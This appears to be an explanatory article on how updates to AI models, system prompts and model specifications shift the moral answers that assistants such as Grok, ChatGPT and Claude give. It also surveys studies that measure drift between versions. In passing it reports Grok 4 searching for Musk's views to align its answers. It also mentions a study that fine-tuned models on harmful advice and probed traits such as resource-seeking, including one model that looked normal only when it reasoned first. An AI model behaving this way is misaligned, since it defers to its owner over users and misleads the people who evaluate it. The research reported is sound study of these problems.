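# How AI model updates change the moral answers millions of people receive at once

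## What a moral default is and how a new version changes it

In July 2025, a user on X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok named misinformation, and Musk apologised for the answer, Latin Times (2025) reported. He promised to "fix that by morning", and according to WBUR (2025), Grok then gave low fertility rates as its answer to the same question.

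A moral default is the answer an AI assistant gives to a moral question when neither the user nor the business deploying the assistant has asked for a particular view. Many of the moral questions people ask assistants such as Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are contested, meaning that large parts of a population disagree about them. Examples include abortion, euthanasia and the treatment of animals. Each assistant runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts during training.

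### The forms a default takes

A model's default response can be a refusal rather than an opinion. When a reporter asked an earlier version of Grok whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, it replied that it could not answer "without neutral statistics", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) treats avoiding a polarising topic as an agenda of its own rather than as neutral, on the ground that silence favours the status quo.

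An assistant can also describe several views without taking a stance, which OpenAI wants for most moral questions. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, for example, the assistant should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives. OpenAI asks the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support, so the answer still depends on an estimate of how widely people hold each view and a judgment about which people to count.

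Leaning is harder to spot because the assistant gives no verdict, but its choice and order of considerations favour one side. OpenAI illustrates it with a question about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The answer OpenAI approves gives the advantages of each option. The answer it rejects lists ethical, environmental and social reasons for adoption and mentions breeding mainly in connection with puppy mills. Every sentence in a leaning answer may be true, and a user who sees only that answer has nothing to compare it with. A test that records only "yes", "no" or "declined" will also miss the lean.

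Finally, an assistant can state a verdict. OpenAI reserves this for questions it regards as settled. For example, it wants the assistant to say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

The developer therefore decides which form suits which question, and that decision is itself a moral judgment. OpenAI concedes that its neutrality may be controversial, since the assistant may stay neutral on matters that some people consider plainly wrong. A more intelligent model would not remove the problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone does not determine which tradeoffs to make on ethics and values, and that people need a public text they can argue over. OpenAI also says that it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but it cannot avoid doing some of that, because somebody has to separate questions like euthanasia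 from questions like slavery.

### What counts as a new version

A model version is a particular state of a model and its standing instructions, whether or not its public name has changed. For example, on 6 August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product kept the July versions under the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the versions only by month of release.

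A silent update is a change to a model's behaviour that the developer makes without notice and without changing the model's name. In February 2025, for example, xAI briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and the public learned of it because users found the instruction, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. Even announced updates may be only partly described. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce many changes made under an existing name, such as the update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, but that entry covers readability, pacing and bullet points, so readers could not learn from it whether the model's answer on euthanasia had changed. Some changes also have effects the developer did not intend. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an adjustment on 10 January had unintentionally shortened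 the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning in its "Extended" setting, and it restored the old level 25 days after the change.

### Where a developer can change a default

Training shapes a model's moral defaults at the deepest level. Developers first train the model to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and the mix of that writing makes some answers more likely than others. They then train it on examples of good answers and on preferences. People or other models rank several answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the highest-ranked ones more likely. If the raters keep preferring answers on abortion that give no verdict, the model will learn to give none, even if nobody wrote a rule about abortion.

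A change of this kind reaches users only after training, testing and release. OpenAI's release notes give a rough sense of the pace. They list changes to ChatGPT's everyday "Instant" models on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026, though the company mostly doesn't say whether it retrained a model or changed something else.

Training is also hard to confine to one behaviour. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that, on Anthropic's present understanding, training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model that learns to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might generalise that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs.

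They present that as a risk to avoid, not a measured result, but OpenAI has recorded a similar case. In June 2025 it released a version of its o4-mini model meant to improve the length of answers. Its automated monitoring then detected a rise in content flags, and OpenAI withdrew the version within a week. It seems reasonable to infer that an update aimed at warmth or directness could unintentionally shift moral answers.

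A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The document affects a model's answers indirectly, by guiding training and evaluation, so editing it changes no answers by itself. OpenAI says that it usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, and it gives several reasons why its models fall short of the document. Training may lag behind an edit or teach something that conflicts with it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training may do so for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

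According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution in training to produce synthetic data (training text that a model has written) and to rank responses. But Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals in the text.

So a drafter can be exact about a single question and still be uncertain how the text will affect the model. The degree of uncertainty probably depends on the kind of text. Much of the Model Spec consists of specific rules with sample answers. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate values and judgment, and explains its reasoning at length. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, put its constitution at over 35,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.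 According to an article in Lawfare, other tools may govern particular exchanges, while a constitution's high-level values may reach complex and unpredictable settings.

A revised value would probably change more answers than a revised rule, and outsiders would find it harder to trace a new answer back to a line of text. The public text is also only part of the guidance. OpenAI notes that the published Model Spec may omit details, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes supplementary guidelines on specific issues such as medical advice.

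The system prompt is much faster to change. The developer or deployer places these instructions before every conversation and can edit them without retraining the model. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI made this point to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. xAI had changed Grok's prompt on a Monday, and users were complaining of a new slant by Tuesday. A developer can undo such an edit just as quickly.

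A system prompt is written in ordinary language and can control a model's answers precisely when the instruction is narrow, but it is much less precise on broad questions of outlook. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok, which it recreated by applying xAI's old system prompts. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the result, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports the same split. If the aim was a general move to the right, answers to the moral questions largely moved in the opposite direction.

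Developers also use system prompts to patch side effects that arise elsewhere. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that would not rule out an accidental lean.

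Routing can change a default without changing any model. A router is software that decides which model answers a given message. In autumn 2025 OpenAI used one to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to its slower reasoning models, and on 3 October it announced that it would send them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead. A developer can redirect messages as soon as a suitable model is running, and can target a whole class of conversations if the router recognises them correctly. The user also gets the rest of the other model's behaviour, including its defaults on questions the router's designers never considered.

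ChatGPT also switches models for reasons other than topic. It moves paying users to a smaller model when they reach a usage limit, and when OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on the successor models. Someone could have begun a discussion of assisted dying with one model and finished it with another. OpenAI says ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask.

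### Why one edit reaches everyone

A developer serves many users by running many copies of a model version, all with the same weights and standing instructions. Two people who ask the same question will seldom get identical wording, because the model chooses its words partly at random and users' saved preferences can add further differences, but the underlying tendency is the same in every copy. Once the developer replaces the weights or edits the instructions, the next answer comes from the new version, and the developer doesn't have to persuade any user first. By contrast, when a medical association revises its guidance on end-of-life care, thousands of doctors must read the revision, and some will disagree and carry on as before.

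This is why Askell and colleagues want people to be able to find and correct faults in a given version of Claude, including mistaken views, before those faults spread.

"Everyone" here means everyone on the same version, and a company may serve several versions at once, as with the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. The release of a new version to users, called a rollout, can also happen in stages; OpenAI described GPT-5 as "slowly rolling out" across its plans. Software developers who build on a model may be able to keep using a pinned version, a dated copy of the model, after the default has changed. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available to developers through its programming interface.

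### Why a default matters when users can override it

Developers can fairly respond to worries about their influence by saying that users can ask for something else. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes most of the Model Spec as guidelines that users and developers can override, and the assistant should generally make the case for one side of a dispute when asked. A user who wants the strongest argument against euthanasia can get it in a few seconds.

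But people can only override a default if they know it exists. OpenAI describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and a person who asks whether euthanasia is wrong has stated none. OpenAI also deliberately lets only an explicit instruction change its objectivity default, while hints and context are enough to change tone or style. This keeps answers from drifting toward users' presumed opinions, but it also means that users who give no instruction get the developer's choice. If an answer leans to one side, it leaves out the considerations users would need to notice the lean.

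People other than the user can also override a default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant argues against the policy when a user asks its view. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Strictly speaking, that answer is no longer a default, and an update to the default may never reach that business's customers.

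### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about model updates is that an update changes the model's moral answers, that the change reaches everyone at about the same time, and that people's own moral views then change. Any of these claims could be true while the next is false.

Showing that answers change requires asking successive versions the same questions in the same words, many times each, so that chance variation is not mistaken for a shift. A single before-and-after comparison, like the one about Western civilisation, shows that a new answer appeared but not how often the old version would have given it. Reported cases also over-represent crude changes, because they come to light when someone notices and objects. Developers' documents are good evidence of what they intend but only indirect evidence of how their models behave, since OpenAI and Anthropic both admit a gap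 between the two. Developers' compliance scores need care too, since OpenAI attributes a small part of its newer models' improvement to having judged older models against more recent policies.

To tell whether a change reaches everyone at once, we need release dates, rollout schedules and usage figures. OpenAI writes of systems that interact with hundreds of millions of users, but the reach of a change depends on how many people use the changed version and how many of them ask it moral questions.

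A change in Grok's answers is not evidence that its users' views change too, though this is the claim people most often assume. Patrick Murphy, the chief executive of an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a tool like Grok "could shape narratives, sway public opinion, or help mobilize voters", and he may be right. Evidence on uptake, the extent to which people change their own judgment or conduct because of an answer, comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different answers and compare their judgments afterwards, preferably again some weeks later. Research on how norms pass between people and places is also relevant, because a person who hears one view from an assistant still hears others from family, colleagues and clergy.

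## What developers have written about contested moral questions, edition by edition

OpenAI published the first edition of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it many times since. Because the company publishes each edition with a changelog, readers can see when it reworded a rule. A reworded rule shows that OpenAI changed its intentions, or at least how it describes them, even if its models' answers stayed the same.

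### The first edition

Two of the ten default behaviours in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* bear directly on contested moral questions: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Under the first, the assistant should by default present information "in a clear and evidence-based manner". Under the second, it should "aim to inform, not influence" while making users feel heard (quoted in Virtualization Review, 2024). OpenAI expected the objectivity rule to be the most contentious, since people disagree about what is objective and true.

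That short wording suits factual disputes better than moral ones. Two people can agree on how many patients ask for assisted dying and what safeguards exist, and still disagree about whether it is wrong. One contributor to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wanted the model to separate factual claims from value judgments. It would tend to say "if X is what you value then do Y" instead of presenting "both sides". Asked about euthanasia, such an assistant might explain what follows from putting personal choice first and what follows from treating life as inviolable, so that the user sees where the disagreement lies without being given a verdict.

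The rule against changing minds drew a different objection in the same discussion. The objection was that a model has no clear reason to spend words assuring users that they can believe what they wish, since it seems like a benefit if good information changes someone's mind. Taken literally, the 2024 rule did not distinguish between manipulating a person and correcting a mistake on which the person's moral view depended.

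### The February 2025 rewrite

In its next major edition, OpenAI gathered this material under the heading "Seek the truth together" and replaced "Don't try to change anyone's mind" with "Don't have an agenda". OpenAI described the aim as a balance between not steering users with an agenda and still giving them critical feedback when appropriate.

The 2024 rule concerned the assistant's effect on the user, while its replacement concerns what the assistant is trying to do. In an example from the October 2025 edition, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." OpenAI approves an answer that argues for taxes. It rejects one that would have fitted the 2024 rule quite well, in which the assistant tells the user they are entitled to their opinion and that it isn't there to convince them.

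| Rule | May 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Present information "in a clear and evidence-based manner" | On moral questions, give context "without taking a stance", but say clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong | Approach questions objectively, and adopt a viewpoint only when a user or developer explicitly asks |
| Influence | "Inform, not influence" | Never steer users in pursuit of an agenda, but argue a side on request | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |

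The rewrite also pushed models to engage more, which OpenAI called "intellectual freedom". It said no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, so long as the model wasn't causing significant harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, the new text replaced a default of extreme caution, and OpenAI expected models to take clear stances on issues such as disinformation. If training followed the text, models probably refused fewer contested moral questions and gave more balanced descriptions, rather than more verdicts. Joanne Jang, of OpenAI's model behaviour team, conceded that the company could not create one model whose behaviour standards everyone in the world would love.

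The core of the objectivity rule then did not change. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the February 2025 aim of representing significant viewpoints fairly "without imposing an editorial stance", and the same phrase appears in the October edition. OpenAI justifies the rule there by saying that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

### Which questions OpenAI treats as settled

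OpenAI uses two criteria to decide when its assistant should give a plain answer. The first is whether a question concerns a fundamental human rights violation, such as genocide or slavery. The second is whether a question has no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective, in which case the assistant should avoid "false neutrality". Applying either criterion requires judgment. For example, opponents of abortion often regard it as a violation of the right to life, and many of its defenders regard a ban as a violation of women's rights, so both sides could claim that the human rights criterion covers their view.

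The sample answers therefore matter a great deal, and some address difficult questions. In February 2025 OpenAI included the question "Do Black lives matter?" and approved an answer that said yes without qualification and explained that the phrase is also a civil rights slogan and the name of a group. TechRadar did not object to that answer, but it criticised how ChatGPT tried to "thread the needle" on the follow-up, "Don't all lives matter?"

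By October 2025 neither exchange appeared in the objectivity section. OpenAI's example of a question with a clear answer was now whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Hardly anyone disputes that they should, so the example gives a model almost no help with borderline questions. OpenAI also kept a harder case, which asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. The approved answer is just "Yes".

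Other samples show that objectivity still involves choices about tone. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves a warm "Absolutely!" and rejects an answer that adds the nation's unfinished work for marginalised communities. OpenAI's reason is that the rejected answer implies there is a correct approach to the holiday. That is a fair account of how it would sound to someone who just wants to celebrate, but a user who thinks the holiday is morally compromised could say that the approved answer also takes a side.

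OpenAI also leaves open whether the assistant should claim to have opinions. In one approved answer to "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the assistant denies having any. In another, it begins "Hmm, I believe that it's a complex topic" and then gives the arguments of proponents and critics. If a user insists that it pick a side, the approved reply is to announce the flip of an imaginary coin and answer "YES". If a model followed this sample exactly, a survey that forced it to answer yes or no would record meaningless coin flips.

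Some changes in 2025 and 2026 affected moral advice without changing the objectivity rule. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which no user or developer can override. In one of its examples, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. OpenAI wants the assistant to help the user think it through, and rejects the answer "Honestly? Yes." Many people's moral questions are more like this one than like a debate about euthanasia.

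In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, so assistants may now properly apply different defaults to teenagers and adults. The August 2026 edition clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for moral questions because people often build disputed claims into them, and an assistant that challenges such a claim starts taking part in the dispute.

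### The October 2026 edition

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the reason is that more capable models need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits.

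Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the objectivity rule among its firmer criteria but removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that style should adapt to each person's language, culture and preferences. As before, only an explicit request changes the objectivity rule.

A new example applies this to memory. A user who said "I'm a committed Democrat" in an earlier conversation now asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The approved answer reports what supporters and critics say. The rejected answer opens with the statement that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for federal agencies to do their jobs.

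In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old. His main new criticism was that in many of the added examples, several considerations all point to the same answer, so neither the model nor the reader learns what to do in difficult cases. The older example about tall people has the same weakness. On the committed Democrat, thezvi agreed that declaring a party allegiance is not a request for slanted coverage, but he worried about what models would infer from a document that has to warn them against treating it as one.

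Two less noticed changes could matter more for moral defaults. OpenAI added a default of following relevant social norms. Norms on sex, family, religion and the treatment of animals differ greatly between and within countries, so a model that follows "relevant" norms needs a way to choose whose norms are relevant. OpenAI also dropped the sections telling the assistant to love humanity and be curious, and thezvi objected that these had never been matters of style.

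The new edition, however, is unusually direct about the limits on a model's moral role. OpenAI writes that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will conclude as a decision the user has already made. For example, an assistant that expects most people to eventually accept vegetarianism should not answer as though they already have.

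### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's first published constitution, from 2023, was a list of short principles for comparing answers. Some came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from sources such as Apple's terms of service. A model typically used a principle to choose among several responses, for example by preferring the one least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience. A reader could not work out from the list what Claude would say about euthanasia, because Claude's defaults emerged from many comparisons.

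The 2026 text, by Askell and colleagues, replaces the list with explanation and addresses contested questions directly. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and represent several perspectives where there is no moral or empirical consensus. Like most professionals who deal with the public, it should generally not volunteer its political opinions. A business that deploys Claude can change these defaults.

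Anthropic and OpenAI want similar behaviour on a question like abortion, but their reasoning differs a little. In one of OpenAI's approved answers, the assistant says it has no opinions. Anthropic compares Claude to a professional, which suggests reticence, since a doctor who declines to discuss abortion politics with a patient may well have a view. Anthropic also says that Claude talks with so many people that pressing its own views on them could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and that copies of one model make highly correlated choices.

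Anthropic also treats some moral questions as settled. Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep a strong default toward norms that most people share, including opposition to murder, torture and exploitation. Their short list of absolute prohibitions applies to actions, such as helping someone build weapons capable of mass casualties, and not to opinions. To separate settled questions from open ones, OpenAI appeals to human rights and Anthropic to broad agreement, but each company's own staff decide what those standards cover.

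The two documents' methods may be diverging. thezvi describes OpenAI's five values as still "deontological", meaning principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks this contrast has, if anything, widened. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* instead says that OpenAI's move echoes Anthropic's approach. Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenAI now organises its text around values, as a constitution might, but still expresses most of its guidance as instructions with levels of authority.

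### Public consultation

Before the February 2025 edition, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 members of the public reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said the results informed some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

Later in 2025, OpenAI ran a larger exercise, which it called collective alignment, focused on prompts for which the ideal behaviour may be subjective. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three answers meant to cover different realistic opinions on how best to respond, and added one from its GPT-4o model. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts, ranking the four answers, explaining their choices, scoring ready-made criteria and writing their own. OpenAI then compared the participants' reasoning with its own principles and with the explanations of an automated ranker based on the Model Spec.

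This design measures how people want an assistant to answer, not what they believe. Someone who opposes euthanasia and someone who supports it may both prefer a balanced answer, and that agreement would support neutrality. But participants could only rank answers that OpenAI's models had written, so the written criteria were their main way of asking for something else. OpenAI also decided which disagreements should lead to a revision. In its notes on the September 2025 edition, OpenAI credits the process with "several other improvements" but doesn't identify them, so readers of the notes cannot match a participant's complaint to a changed rule.

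### Government demands

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI bought by the US government. According to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the order barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and required the systems that agencies buy to demonstrate "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts for language models.

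The order governs federal purchasing, not the answers that ChatGPT or Claude gives the public. It could still affect those answers, because a developer that sells similar models to agencies and consumers has a commercial reason to keep one set of defaults. The order also gives vendors a reason to publish a model's system prompt, specification or evaluations, since doing so can meet part of the neutrality requirement.

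The published editions give little sign that the order changed what OpenAI wrote. OpenAI had adopted its neutral stance by February 2025, five months before the order, and the key phrases were the same in October. The clearest development after July was OpenAI's publication of a test for political bias, which the company presented as part of its existing commitment to seeking the truth together. Commercial pressure may have influenced the timing, but OpenAI's documents can't establish that.

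European pressure has so far focused more on disclosure than on content. According to Wikipedia's *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories with the most advanced models to provide a specification of how they intend a model to operate, including its principles, how it ranks conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed. Signatories can choose either neutrality or a firm position on euthanasia, as long as they write the choice down.

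The Model Spec also leaves room for governments. OpenAI promises that adapting ChatGPT to a particular country will never override rules above the weakest level of authority, including the rule on objectivity. But it makes an exception for legal compliance, so a national law on how assistants may discuss abortion or homosexuality could change the default in that country. OpenAI commits to being transparent about significant changes of this kind, "especially" where they could affect fundamental human rights.

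### How well the models follow the text

OpenAI tested how well its systems followed the February 2025 edition, using difficult prompts for each principle that models generated and experts reviewed. It reported that its newer system did significantly better than its best system of May 2024, and it credited most of the gain to better training. The announcement's text gives no figures, but OpenAI released the prompts, so other researchers could repeat the test.

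OpenAI's later bias test comes closer to contested questions. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written with varying political slants, and five ways an answer can show bias. The company's models stayed near objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. When bias appeared, the model most often expressed a personal opinion, covered one side more fully than the other, or escalated the user's charged language.

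According to Briefly, OpenAI estimated that its GPT-5 models were about 30 percent less biased than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual responses showed signs of political bias. Most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers alone must be higher, perhaps much higher. In a billion responses, 0.01 percent would be 100,000.

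A critical article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, points out that OpenAI never defines "bias". According to the article, OpenAI's test targets a few behaviours, such as acting as though the model had its own political opinions. That makes it a reasonable check on whether a model follows the objectivity rule, but it can't show whether the rule requires neutrality on the right questions. A model that gave a balanced answer to a question with one right answer would still score well.

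### Gaps between the documents and the answers

The date on an edition is a poor guide to when behaviour changed. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), a copy of the first draft, stated that the company had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it came from guidance already in use for training. The first edition therefore described a mix of established practice and plans. Two and a half years later, according to CNA, OpenAI admitted that its current models did not fully reflect the October 2026 edition and said it was exploring new training methods to help them internalise the edition's principles.

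Other updates can also come out on the same date. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a notice, also dated 29 October, that OpenAI was making GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for signed-out users and those on its Free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change. Anyone comparing ChatGPT's moral answers before and after that day could find a difference on one plan and none on another, and could not attribute either result to the new Model Spec.

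Much of the guidance that shapes models' default answers also remains private. OpenAI can add system messages, and developers building on its models may not know what these contain or even that they exist, whereas xAI publishes system prompts for Grok. The preference data used in training is even harder to inspect, so new instructions to raters could shift a model's default answer on assisted dying without any change to the Model Spec's sentence on euthanasia.

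## Tests that put the same moral questions to successive versions

Outsiders cannot see the instructions a developer gives its raters, but they can question the model before and after an update. The difficulty is separating the effect of the update from the ordinary variation in the model's answers.

### What a fair comparison requires

The questions must stay the same, including the order of the answer options and their labels. Researchers also need to know exactly which versions they are comparing. Developers using a company's programming interface can often choose between a pinned version with a date in its name and a name such as "gpt-5-chat-latest", which the company can switch to a newer version at any time. Aksoy, Weber and Rutinowski, who studied political bias in successive versions of ChatGPT, relied on dated names for this reason.

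Each question needs many answers from each version. Suppose a model, asked whether a doctor may help a dying patient end her life, answers yes 70 percent of the time. If a researcher asks two identical copies once each, their answers will differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the researcher may report a change that never happened. Even with 100 answers from each copy, the standard error of the difference between them, which measures how far apart chance alone tends to push the results, is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 6.5 percentage points.

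*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will detect a real change of that size 80 percent of the time. In the example of the dying patient, that comes to 18 points. Detecting a 5-point shift on that question would take more than 1,300 answers from each version.

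Researchers can measure chance variation by asking the same version the same questions more than once. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024), an early study of updates, did this while comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Kaplan, it found large changes on several tasks. It also reported how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, with rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. Both models are now outdated, but Kaplan calls these rates the closest published counterpart of the check he recommends.

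Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, argues that nobody can interpret a reported shift, such as a rise in a model's rate of bad answers from 0.4 to 0.9 percent, without knowing how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ. To measure this, he runs what he calls a null test, in which he samples one model twice and compares the samples as though they came from different versions. Across 40 model configurations, the differences averaged 0.6 points because those in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, but the two samples typically differed by about 3 points.

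Kaplan's questions tested traits such as whether a model would seek more resources than its task needed. He used two small models whose weights anyone can download, and he changed them himself by training them on harmful advice. His results therefore don't transfer directly to ChatGPT's answers on abortion, but they give a sense of scale. With 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, he could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that gave the same kind of answer 95 percent of the time. When a model's answers were more mixed, the smallest detectable shift was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

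Kaplan also found, in a preliminary run, that the overall score across seven traits did not move even though some individual traits did, so an average can hide a change. The amount of reasoning mattered even more. One model he had trained on mostly harmful medical advice looked normal when it reasoned before answering, but gave the desired answer 30 points less often when he switched reasoning off. A developer who changes only the reasoning time, as OpenAI did by accident with GPT-5.2 in January 2026, might therefore change the model's answers.

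### Driving dilemmas and the labels on the options

Some of the most detailed comparisons of moral choices cover models that developers have since replaced. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put driving dilemmas to 52 models. In each, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must decide who dies by choosing "Case 1" or "Case 2". The scenarios vary in nine respects, such as the victims' age, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

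For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often a model spared one kind of victim than the other, averaging over everything else. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score near 1 or −1 means the feature almost entirely determines the model's choice. The researchers gave most models 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios, enough for chance variation to largely average out.

Some updates changed a model's moral preferences substantially. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who obeyed the law (0.7), but this preference fell to about 0 in later versions. Its preference for sparing women over men shrank from 0.5 to 0.2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians (0.7) between two numbered releases. GPT-4, by contrast, hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024.

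Some updates moved models closer to the human choices in the original Moral Machine experiment, from which the researchers took their method, and others moved them further away. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet moved closer between versions 3 and 3.5, while its smaller Claude Haiku moved away. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama was twice as far from human choices in version 3.1 as in version 3.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, give a reason to doubt some of these changes. They re-examined an earlier study by Takemoto, whose prompts the 52-model study reused. They repeated his experiment with a Llama 2 model and got almost identical results. But when they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model's choices often reversed. Swapping which scenario carried which label also changed the results.

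Oh and Demberg found a second fault in how the earlier study generated its scenarios, which placed certain kinds of victim under one label more often than the other. When they balanced the scenarios, some models had no significant preference on several features and chose more or less at random.

A model's tendency to favor one label could affect comparisons between versions. In an example prompt from Oh and Demberg, Case 1 kills the pedestrians and Case 2 kills the passengers. If many scenarios followed that order, an update that only changed which label a model tended to pick would look like a change in its moral preference. Gemini 1.5 Flash may really have changed its preference, but somebody would have to rerun both releases with the labels swapped to be sure.

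The models did much better on scenarios where one option was plainly right, and they stayed accurate when Oh and Demberg reworded the prompts. Wording seems to have the most influence where no answer is clearly correct, which is also where people are most likely to disagree.

### Shifts between versions in 2025

*Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots* (Han and Chua, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of newer models with repeated runs. In the last week of August 2025, Han and Chua gave the Defining Issues Test, a long-established test of moral reasoning, ten times each to Claude 4, Claude 4.1, ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5. The test contains five stories, including one in which a doctor must decide whether to give an overdose of painkiller to a frail patient in pain. For each story, the chatbot chooses an action, rates 12 considerations for their importance and ranks the top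 four.

The main score measures how heavily a chatbot's rankings favour moral ideals and fair procedures over personal interests and existing rules. Claude's score fell from 63.0 to 57.6 with the update, while ChatGPT's rose from 59.4 to 63.8. Scores varied less between runs of the same chatbot, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.9 points, and both changes were statistically significant.

Two companies' updates in the same month moved their chatbots in opposite directions by about 5 points. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent adjustments to Claude's training may explain the fall in its score, but they didn't test this. The change was modest, since all four chatbots stayed in the category for the most principled type of reasoning. None of the six measures Han and Chua report records what the chatbot decided. Claude could have ranked different considerations highest and still given the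 same verdict on the overdose, or changed its verdict with little effect on its score.

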